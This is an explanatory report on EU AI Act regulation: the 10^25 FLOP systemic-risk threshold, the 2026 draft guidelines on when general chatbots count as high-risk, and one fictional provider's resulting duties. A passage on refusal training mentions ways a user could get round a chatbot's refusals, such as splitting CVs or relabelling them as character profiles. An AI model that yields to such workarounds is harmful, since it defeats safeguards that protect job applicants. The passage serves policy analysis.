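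Outsiders have only an estimate of the training compute for the largest model of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares this with some earlier models. The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from the calculation above, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU threshold |
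|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 6.4 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10^26 | 94 |

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Training compute is not a close guide to capability. The 400-billion-parameter model took eleven times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, yet DeepSeek's model was not far behind the leading models of its time. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training for step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI (2026) names R1 as an example of Chinese open models closing in on American frontier models that were only months older. For R1 to pass the threshold, DeepSeek would have had to use twice as much computation to turn V3 into R1 as it had used to train V3. Neither V3 nor R1 is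 on Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold.

Epoch AI has also tested the relationship between training compute and benchmark scores more systematically than a single pair of models allows. Where companies do not disclose their training compute, it estimates the figure from benchmark scores, and it checked this method on models whose compute it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model, scored as if it had used more than four times its actual compute. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but performed like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. A mid-sized Llama 3 model also used less than 10^25 FLOP but performed like one trained with twice that amount.

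If capability is what matters, an error of this size is much too large for deciding which side of 10^25 a model belongs on, though it is tolerable for telling a 10^24 model from a 10^26 model.

A model can be more capable than its training compute suggests for several reasons, one of which is algorithmic progress. Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so the same amount of computation produces more capability each year. Epoch AI declined to infer the training compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores because this progress would probably have made the estimate too high. Because of algorithmic progress alone, a model just under the fixed threshold in 2026 should be considerably better than one just over it in 2023.

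Distillation widens the gap between a model's ability and its counted training compute. A developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. Under the guidelines, the provider counts the computation used to generate the answers, unless they are public, but not the computation used to train the large model. Epoch AI considers o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, the small versions of OpenAI's reasoning models, likely to be under the line and puts o1 and o3 above it. A company could also keep its largest model for internal use and sell only distilled versions, each under 10^25 FLOP.

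Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success, counts towards the total. It is difficult to measure with the basic formula, which assumes that the model reads each token once and learns from it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of the tokens itself, and many attempts may be discarded. A provider that tracks its chip use can add up this compute, but an outsider who knows only the size of the model and its original training data will miss it.

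The threshold does not count the computation a model uses when answering. A reasoning model can work on a hard question for minutes or hours, and the same trained model does better if its provider allows it more time. Training compute has therefore become less important to the performance users get. Epoch AI does not infer training compute from the scores of reasoning models because the relationship between compute and scores may be different for them.

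Large training runs can also produce disappointing models. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, although its training took about three times as much computation as GPT-4's. According to Epoch AI, the later GPT-4.1 performed better.

These problems make compute a flawed measure of capability, but a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while benchmark results require a finished or nearly finished model. A regulator that waited for those results might learn about a dangerous model only shortly before its release, or afterwards. Compute is also a single number that an official can check against invoices and chip records, whereas benchmark scores depend on which tests somebody chooses, how long the model may spend on each answer and whether the answers have leaked into its training data.

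Compute also helps predict capability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls it a useful proxy and points to its link with benchmark performance. The largest training runs still produce many of the most capable models. Most mistakes involve smaller training runs, either efficient models that stay under the line or older ones that remain above it.

For this reason, the threshold works best as a way for the Commission to decide which models to examine first. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so the Act allows mistakes in either direction to be corrected. DeepSeek's models would have been natural candidates for review under Annex XIII, given their performance and popularity. But both corrections require an individual decision, whereas the presumption applies automatically. If the Commission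 rarely designates models below the threshold, models like R1 will stay outside the systemic-risk class however capable they are.

### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It lists another 22 that probably used less but that it can't rule out. The list stops in mid-2025, so it omits GPT-5 and all models from 2026, and today's number must be higher.

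Even the count of 33 is uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the estimates as highly precise and calls ten speculative. For eight models it gives no figure and infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they exceed the threshold. Developers have become more secretive since then. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and that many of these are the newest leading models.

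The count of 33 also differs from the number of models in the legal class. The list covers models worldwide, including some that may not have been offered in the EU and one, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, that was still in training. The Commission might also count several entries as one model if they share a pretraining run.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts a steep rise to between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. These models may come from fewer companies, since the 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from twelve developers, and 19 of the models are from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A provider can reuse much of its risk management from one model to the next, so the burden grows more slowly than the number of models.

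### The push to raise the line

In July 2025, days before the duties began to apply, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Act already has such a mechanism, but a provider must notify first and argue its case while the duties apply.

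France had a clear interest in a higher threshold because Mistral, based in Paris, is the only EU company on Epoch AI's list. A tenfold increase would have removed both of Mistral's models, which are estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It would also have removed nearly all the other models, since only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26 among the 25 with a numerical estimate.

These governments wanted to help their own companies, but they may still be right. A model like GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 but is far behind it in 2026, so treating every new model of that size as one of the world's most advanced is hard to reconcile with the Act's own definition. Lawmakers expected this problem, and Recital 111, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve and for adding capability benchmarks.

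But raising the compute threshold would release older and weaker models from the class while letting more models like R1 escape the presumption of systemic risk. Raising it also means treating a model's risk as dependent on how it ranks against other models. A model that can help somebody build a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out, although releasing it may add less danger if equally capable models are already freely available.

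A new fixed threshold would also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold roughly every seventeen months. In 2025, it forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, although its more cautious and more aggressive scenarios for 2027 ranged from 10 to 80. A threshold defined as a share of the largest known training run would rise automatically, but a company planning a model could not be sure where the line would be when training ended. Combining a higher threshold with capability tests, as Recital 111 suggests, seems the better option, provided that the Commission is willing to designate efficient models in the meantime.

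California already uses the higher threshold. SB 53, its frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that retraining counts towards the compute total, as it does in the EU. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example above would fall under the EU's rules for systemic-risk models but not under SB 53, and GPT-6 Astra far exceeds both thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 is below both, but only the EU can still cover it, because SB 53 does not let an official designate a model below the threshold. The revenue test spares small companies more directly than a higher compute threshold would, but it also gives lighter duties to a start-up with little revenue and a very powerful model.

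The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, a regulation that it adopts itself and that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission was planning in July 2025 to brief the member states on an update that September, and preferred to keep the matter separate from the wider simplification of EU digital rules. Outside experts had been studying the question for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), which published six of their reports that October, including one on training-compute thresholds.

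No decision followed, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. In May, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review". The Digital Omnibus did not change it, and the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25. When the scientific panel met on 23 November to plan its first work, the European Commission's list of topics did not include the threshold. It covered evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and wider social risks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

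## The 2026 draft guidelines that could make a general chatbot high-risk

The compute threshold sorts models, but ChatGPT is also a system, and a system's risk tier depends on its intended purpose. The Act does not explain how to determine the intended purpose of a product sold for nearly every use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, propose treating high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. The system would then be high-risk.

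The draft came after the Commission's 2 February 2026 deadline for issuing the guidelines, which was six months before the high-risk rules were then due to apply. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a spokesperson said the Commission took longer because it wanted as much feedback as possible. The delay also helped speed the Digital Omnibus through the legislature.

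The chapter on Annex III runs to 147 pages, with examples for each sensitive use, while the rule for general-purpose systems takes up one paragraph of a five-page chapter on general principles. Like the Commission's guidelines on models, these guidelines will not be binding, but they are also written for the market surveillance authorities, the regulators that will check how providers have classified their systems.

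### Paragraphs 10 to 13

Paragraph 10 repeats the Act's definition of intended purpose, which relies on the provider's own documents. It distinguishes this from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is defined as use outside the intended purpose, so a provider can foresee a use without intending it. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe what their system does and where it is meant to be used, "leaving no ambiguity". If the system is meant for many contexts, they should describe those too.

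Paragraph 12 covers systems with several purposes, including general-purpose AI systems. In it, the Commission adds contracts, terms of service and usage policies to the Act's list of relevant documents. This helps providers, who usually ban particular uses in those documents.

Under the rule, a system is high-risk if the documents present it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and do not limit its application consistently or exclude high-risk uses. Its purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", and nobody has to show that the provider wanted recruiters or banks as customers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that it may set a high bar.

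The next sentence, which has caused most of the trouble, states that this will be the case "in particular" where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. "In particular" normally introduces an example, so the sentence does not seem to replace the two conditions with a test of capability. But it does make foreseeability part of the definition of purpose, even though paragraph 10 has just used it to describe misuse.

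Under paragraph 12, "merely asserting" in the terms of service that high-risk uses are excluded is not enough if the provider's examples, presentation or product positioning promote those uses. On this wording, a ban in the terms can still count if the rest of the material doesn't contradict it. The paragraph's last sentence is stricter. Any limits should be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials", which could mean that a provider has to repeat the ban in all of them.

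Under paragraph 13, providers classify their own systems and the authorities supervise them. In the Annex III chapter, the European Commission adds that providers must do this before the system goes on the market, whether or not anyone ends up using it. A chatbot company therefore can't wait to see whether recruiters use its product before classifying it.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system whose purpose includes an Annex III use can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) of the Act. It has to meet one of four conditions:

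- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by polishing a text that somebody has drafted.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. Checking a teacher's past grades for inconsistencies is an example.
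- It performs a preparatory task for a later assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Software that scores applications, or sorts information into "useful" and "less useful", does more than a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work, so most software that ranks applicants would be high-risk. Using an exception requires a documented assessment and involves a public database, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide.

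Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's purpose, so it does not take the system out of an Annex III category. It can only help to show that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) argued in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that decision-support tools under meaningful human oversight should generally not be classified as high-risk. The Act makes that difficult, because it requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight also exempted a system from the class, a provider could avoid the other requirements by meeting this one.

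BSA's request on recruitment has a similar problem. The software industry group's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) asks the Commission to exempt systems that check whether applicants have the required experience, if a recruiter sets the criteria and reviews the results. But Annex III expressly covers systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications", and checking experience against set criteria is a very common way to filter them.

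The exceptions do little to keep a general chatbot out of the high-risk tier, because they were written for tools with one limited function. A chatbot that the Commission treats as intended for every Annex III use would be intended for evaluating people as well as filing their documents.

### Systems made of several components

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk class by splitting a sensitive task among several programs. One could extract qualifications from CVs, a second compare them with the vacancy, and a third draft the rejection emails. Under paragraph 75, the Commission would assess them as a single system if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate with one another. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* points out that the linked actions must together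 serve an intended high-risk purpose.

The draft illustrates this with software for judges who handle many similar cases. The software extracts and groups the facts of each claim, finds earlier decisions on similar facts and suggests text for the judgment. Extracting and grouping the facts could qualify as a preparatory task if a system did nothing else, but combined with the other two functions it becomes part of a high-risk system.

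Paragraph 76 allows an exception for procedural or preparatory components that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed material into the assessment of an individual case. The law firm Freshfields calls this a limited carve-out. Under paragraph 90, a component that would otherwise qualify for an exception loses it if it forms part of a complex system that materially influences a high-risk decision.

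In September 2026, in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems...*, BSA objected that the maker of a low-risk component could become responsible for a high-risk system because another company built the component into one. Paragraph 75 does treat the combination as one system, but it does not make the component's maker its provider. Under the Act, the provider would normally be the company that sells the combination under its own name.

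BSA's objection to paragraph 90 is much stronger, because that paragraph classifies the component itself. The maker must classify it before release, without knowing what a later customer will build. The Commission could fix this by limiting paragraph 90 to combinations that the component's own provider designs or advertises. It would also need to explain "material influence", which DIHK considers too vague for companies that combine agents from several vendors with open-source parts.

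### When a customer changes the purpose

Article 25 of the Act sets out three cases in which somebody else takes over the provider's duties. In the first, a company puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. In the second, it substantially modifies such a system and the system remains high-risk. The third, in Article 25(1)(c), matters most for chatbots. It applies to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, expressly including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

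Under Article 25(2), the original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider information and technical help, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A clear ban on high-risk uses can therefore free a chatbot company from both the high-risk duties and the duty to help the customer who ends up with them.

It is less clear what counts as changing the purpose. A software firm that turns a chatbot into an applicant-ranking product and sells it has plainly changed its purpose, but a recruiter who pastes ten CVs into a chat window and asks for the best three hasn't changed the software. If the recruiter's use isn't a change of purpose, and the chatbot's provider has validly excluded recruitment, nobody has the provider's duties for a use listed in Annex III. The Commission only paraphrases Article 25 in the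 draft and is preparing separate guidelines on that article.

### One chatbot under different facts

Suppose a company sells a general chatbot to businesses. The terms of service forbid customers from using it to screen job applicants, but a video on the company's website shows a recruiter uploading fifty CVs and receiving a list of the five best candidates.

This chatbot is high-risk under the draft. The European Commission gives a "top 5 candidates" ranking as an example of output from a high-risk recruitment tool. This classification depends little on paragraph 12, because the Act's own definition of intended purpose includes promotional material. The situation is realistic, since many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly refer to recruitment and human resources in their marketing, according to DLA Piper.

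The table changes one part of the example at a time. Where the video shows something other than screening, the provider's other materials consistently exclude evaluating applicants and all other high-risk uses.

| Change to the example | Class under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The video adds that a recruiter always makes the final decision | High-risk | A human reviewer does not change the purpose |
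| The video shows an applicant adapting their own CV to a vacancy | Not high-risk | The applicant controls the use, outside the employer's selection process |
| The video shows the chatbot arranging interview times | Exempt | This is a narrow procedural task |
| The video shows the chatbot writing a job description from tasks and qualifications set by a recruiter | Exempt | This is also a narrow procedural task |
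| The video shows the chatbot choosing the required qualifications itself | High-risk | Those requirements affect who can get the job |
| There is no video, the company advertises the chatbot "for any task", and no document excludes screening | High-risk | Paragraph 12 deems the use to be intended |
| There is no video, the slogan stays, and only the terms of service forbid screening | Unclear | The sentences of paragraph 12 point in different directions |
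| Every relevant document clearly forbids screening and all other high-risk uses | Not high-risk | The provider has consistently excluded these uses |

The unclear case is probably the most common in practice. This company's marketing does not promote screening, so the ban in its terms is not an empty disclaimer of the kind paragraph 12 rejects. But the slogan covers everything and the ban appears in only one document, so the company has not described the limit "across all materials". A sensible reading would require the company to state the ban wherever a customer might otherwise expect the use to be allowed, such as on a page aimed at human resources departments, but not in an advertisement about planning a holiday. The Commission gives no example of an exclusion that works.

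The ban also has to cover much more than recruitment. A company that forbids only applicant screening still leaves other high-risk uses open, such as marking exams and assessing loan applicants. Under the draft, limits should be concrete, and few customers would know what a ban on "all high-risk uses under the AI Act" covered.

The 2026 draft could also miss high-risk use that the provider knows about. Suppose the company's documents are flawless, but its usage data show that thousands of recruiters rank applicants with the chatbot every day. Paragraph 12 depends on how the provider presents the system and does not address what the provider knows about its use, so the company could tolerate this use and stay outside the high-risk class. The Council's abandoned 2022 text would at least have withdrawn the exemption from a provider with good reason to expect misuse.

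### Whether the draft creates a capability test

Paragraph 12 classifies a general-purpose system by both what it can do and what its provider's documents exclude. Two equally capable chatbots could therefore fall into different classes if only one company excludes high-risk uses throughout its documents. BSA leaves out the role of these documents when it argues that the paragraph turns the Act's intended-purpose test into a capability test. It says a general-purpose system would be high-risk wherever high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable, unless the provider prevents every one of them.

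BSA has a better case against the part of paragraph 12 that applies when a provider is silent. The Act refers to the use a provider intends, including its "specific context and conditions", as specified in the provider's materials. A slogan such as "for any task" specifies almost nothing. If the Commission fills the gap with whatever the system can foreseeably do, the system's capabilities determine whether it is high-risk. DIHK similarly argues that this blurs the line between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The Commission is more cautious in a footnote on recruitment elsewhere in the draft, where it explains that software for comparing tenders is not high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating a self-employed bidder.

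The legislative history also favours BSA to some extent, since the final Act left out the Council's 2022 test of possible use.

However, "any task" does include ranking job applicants. If only specific claims counted, a provider could avoid the high-risk category by keeping its advertising vague, even while selling to human resources departments. The Commission's reading is therefore defensible for a company that sells to businesses with sweeping claims about what its product can do at work, but less so for a provider that makes modest claims and forgets to list the excluded uses.

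A general-purpose system can also be high-risk, because general-purpose systems are not a separate risk class. This weakens BSA's further claim that the draft erases a line between general-purpose and high-risk systems that is fundamental to the Act.

BSA's proposed remedy would not achieve much either. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses, but the rule is in the sentence before it. A company that advertised a chatbot for any task and excluded nothing would still be deemed to intend high-risk uses. In its July response, BSA proposed a broader change, under which a system would not be high-risk if its provider presented it as made for general use and "not specifically developed/designed" for high-risk purposes. A provider could then describe its chatbot as a general tool and still let every customer use it for recruitment. But a product can be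 intended for a use without being specially designed for it, as when kitchen scissors are sold for cutting string as well as herbs.

### Whether Article 25 already solves the problem

BSA argues that any high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a customer changes the system's purpose, so Article 25 already makes the customer responsible. This is circular, because Article 25(1)(c) applies only if the use was not already part of the intended purpose, which is the issue paragraph 12 is meant to settle. If the chatbot's advertising shows a recruiter using it to rank applicants, a recruiter who does the same has not changed its intended purpose.

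Article 25 does help BSA in a more limited way. It mentions general-purpose systems that providers have not classified as high-risk, so lawmakers evidently expected such systems to exist. Paragraph 12 is compatible with that as long as providers have a workable way to keep their systems out of the high-risk class. If the Commission or an authority read "across all materials" so strictly that hardly any commercial chatbot could comply, this part of Article 25 would apply to few systems.

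BSA's practical concern is that a chatbot company may not see what its customers do and can't control it. This is a good reason not to hold the company responsible for every hidden use, but it doesn't justify ignoring the company's advertising, which the company does control. BSA also wants the Commission to give examples of sufficient contract terms and documentation, and DIHK asks for sample wording and a checklist. Both requests are reasonable, because a provider cannot reliably comply with a duty to exclude uses "consistently" without examples of what that requires.

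### Whether providers can fence off a use

BSA's most quoted point is that no provider can "technically foreclose every foreseeable high-risk use". Abel Dantas disagrees. He represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission outside advice on the Act and has about 180 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. He attended the forum's first meeting, which included a session on the draft.

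In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Dantas accuses the industry of misrepresenting paragraph 12. Dantas argues that the paragraph does not make every capable model high-risk, since a provider can avoid that classification by genuinely limiting high-risk uses. The claim that providers can't do this is untrue, because they already train models to refuse requests. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT not to explain how to build a bomb, even though its training data contained enough information for it to do so.

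Dantas is right that the industry's account leaves out the way to avoid the classification, but the comparison with bombs is weaker. A model can usually recognise a request for bomb-making instructions from its content, whereas the risk category of a recruitment request can depend on who is asking. An applicant and a recruiter may each paste in the same CV and vacancy and ask how well they match. The Commission places the applicant's use outside the recruitment category. If the model refuses both requests, the provider blocks that legitimate use, but answering both leaves the recruiter's high-risk use available.

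Refusals could still stop obvious cases, such as a request to rank fifty CVs and reject the bottom forty, but a determined recruiter could get around them by uploading the CVs one at a time or relabelling them as character profiles. Users have also bypassed refusals for much more dangerous requests, so Dantas is too confident in saying that nobody can get bomb-making instructions out of ChatGPT. BSA is probably right that complete technical prevention is impossible.

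Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines refers to limits that providers describe in their materials. It does not mention blocking or refusal training, so BSA is objecting to a technical requirement that the text does not contain, and Dantas is defending a stronger rule than the Commission wrote. Refusal training would support a provider's case, since a ban on high-risk uses is more believable when the model refuses them. But under the current wording, a company could probably keep its chatbot outside the high-risk class with clear and consistent documents alone.

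Dantas says a provider has three honest options: comply for the high-risk parts, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that actually prevents high-risk uses. Dantas also wants the high-risk and systemic-risk rules to apply in parallel, as they do under the Act. But the same essay suggests that the rules for general-purpose models are meant for models that do not extend to high-risk uses, a limit the Act does not contain.

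### CDT Europe's request for tighter wording

The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, raised different objections to the draft. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the group wanted the Commission to avoid both overly broad and overly narrow readings of Annex III. The group also asked for clearer rules on when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on the provider's duties, and noted that general-purpose AI may become high-risk in use even if the original provider did not intend this.

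That request addresses the gap shown by the example of the recruiter with ten CVs. Under Article 25, a person who changes an AI system's purpose can become its provider, but the article doesn't define what counts as a change. A clearer rule would therefore help employers as much as chatbot companies. The rule might come in the separate guidelines on Article 25, but a provider classifying a chatbot needs to know it at the same time as the classification rule.

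CDT Europe also argued that a system that materially influences a decision should stay high-risk even if it seems to meet one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). The draft is inconsistent on this. In paragraph 88, the Commission states that there is no separate assessment of risk beyond the four conditions, but a few sentences later it states that they must be read in light of the requirement that the system does not materially influence the outcome. CDT Europe's version would resolve this in favour of the second statement, which better fits the reason for the exceptions. For example, a tool that prepares files for a recruiter but always places some applicants last should stay high-risk even if its maker calls the task preparatory.

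The group also warned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer even when the decision is formally theirs. It thought some of the draft's examples wrongly implied that human oversight could take a system out of the high-risk class. The draft's general rule is already consistent with CDT Europe's view, so on this point the Commission mostly needs to make its examples match the rule.

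### The draft in December 2026

The consultation closed on 23 July 2026 after more than nine weeks, although its official description still gave its length as five. The next day, Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups feared the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI.

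As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines or announced any decision on paragraph 12. BSA was still asking for changes to that paragraph in September. The May wording is the best available guide to how the Commission reads the Act, but a provider cannot assume that the final guidelines will keep it.

The final version also needs to correct the cut-off date for exempting older systems. In the draft, the Commission moves the start of the Annex III rules to 2 December 2027 but keeps the cut-off at the original start date of 2 August 2026. BSA asked the Commission to move the cut-off to December 2027 as well. With that change, a chatbot released in November 2026, which would not be exempt under the draft, would be exempt until its provider significantly changed its design.

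## What each classification would require of one chatbot

Suppose a fictional Canadian company, Calder, trains a language model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sells a chatbot built on it across the EU. Calder earns €2 billion a year worldwide and releases the model and the chatbot together in February 2028, when all the rules described below should apply.

The chatbot has transparency duties whatever its class. Training the model took four times the compute that triggers the presumption of systemic risk, so Calder has both the basic duties of a model provider and the added duties for systemic risk. The high-risk duties would also apply if an Annex III use counted as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines don't settle whether it would. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke,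 shows what each set of duties now contains.

### Transparency to users

Article 50 requires Calder to design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI system no later than their first interaction with it. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. That exception might cover a chatbot on a website that advertises it as AI, but probably not the same chatbot answering a hotel's telephone in a natural voice.

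Calder must also mark the text, images, audio and video that the chatbot generates, so that software can detect that they are artificial. The marking has to be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the type of content. Text is the hardest to mark robustly, because a user can remove most hidden patterns by rewording a paragraph. Standard editing is exempt, so Calder would not have to mark a letter if the chatbot had only corrected its commas.

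Some transparency duties fall on Calder's customers. For example, a business that publishes a deepfake made with the chatbot must disclose that the content is artificial.

The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code on marking and labelling, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Following the code would help Calder show that it complies with Article 50, but would not create a legal presumption that it does. Companies that use other methods should be able to explain and document how those methods comply.

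### The duties of every model provider

Article 53, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, requires four things of Calder as the provider of a general-purpose model:

- technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, which the AI Office and national authorities can request
- information for companies that want to build the model into their own products
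- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including ways to detect and respect publishers' refusals to let others mine their work
- a public summary of the training content, based on a template from the AI Office

Article 53 sets no separate deadline for this work, so Calder must have it ready when the model goes on the market. Because Calder is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU before release. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and deals with the AI Office.

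The information Calder gives other companies matters most if one of them builds a high-risk product. A firm that turns Calder's model into a CV-screening tool has to understand the model's capabilities and limits well enough to meet its own duties. But Calder may protect its trade secrets, and this can easily conflict with the firm's needs. The firm needs to know whether the training data could bias the tool against some applicants, while Calder may consider the make-up of that data its most valuable secret.

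Article 25(4) therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that Calder will provide. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine.

### What open-source release would change

A provider that releases its model as open source does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies, and a provider based outside the EU does not need an EU representative. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. To qualify for the exemptions, a provider must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information.

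The open-source exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, so Calder would gain nothing under Articles 53 and 54 by publishing its model unless it first persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk. An open-source model trained on 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used for Calder's, would normally qualify. The compute threshold therefore matters more to open-source developers than to others, because those who cross it lose the exemption from the basic paperwork as well as taking on the systemic-risk duties.

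Suppliers of open-source tools and components do not need the written agreement under Article 25(4), but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models do. The Act also exempts most open-source AI systems, as distinct from models, but an open-source chatbot must still meet Article 50 and any high-risk rules that apply to it.

### The added duties for a systemic-risk model

Article 55, which covers the most powerful models, requires Calder to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. Calder must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

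The article does not specify when the assessment must take place or how much risk is too much. It covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, which suggests the assessment should start early. But this is somewhat at odds with the Act's exemption for pre-market research and testing, and neither provision clearly requires Calder to finish its assessment before release.

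The rules for high-risk systems are clearer on both points. Providers must test those systems before release, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. The text of the Act itself therefore sets a more explicit pre-release test for a CV-screening tool than for a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon. The Code of Practice fills much of this gap with a detailed procedure. Calder can either follow the Code or show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

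### The high-risk duties

If the chatbot is high-risk, Calder has to meet a much longer list of requirements. The main ones for the product itself are these:

- Risk management continues for as long as the chatbot is in use. Calder identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and tests the chatbot against measures and limits that it set beforehand.
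- Data governance covers the training, validation and test data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Calder must also look for harmful biases and correct them.
- Logging means that the chatbot automatically records events that could reveal a risk or help Calder monitor it.
- Human oversight means that a person can understand the chatbot's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Calder has to help that person stay aware of automation bias.
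- Accuracy and security must be appropriate and consistent. Calder declares the accuracy levels in the instructions for use and protects the chatbot against attacks such as poisoned training data.

Calder also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures covering thirteen subjects, including design control, data management and the responsibilities of managers. Calder must write technical documentation before release and keep it for ten years afterwards.

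Before release, the chatbot must pass a conformity assessment. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, Calder carries out the assessment itself. It verifies its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking also used on toys and electrical goods, and registers the chatbot in a mostly public EU database.

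Self-assessment gives Calder a lot of discretion. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it, and before release Calder would make that judgement. An authority can disagree later, but by then people may have lost jobs or loans because of the chatbot. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas by delegated act, without a new law.

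After release, Calder must monitor how the chatbot performs, and correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if it no longer complies. Calder must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, within ten days if somebody has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

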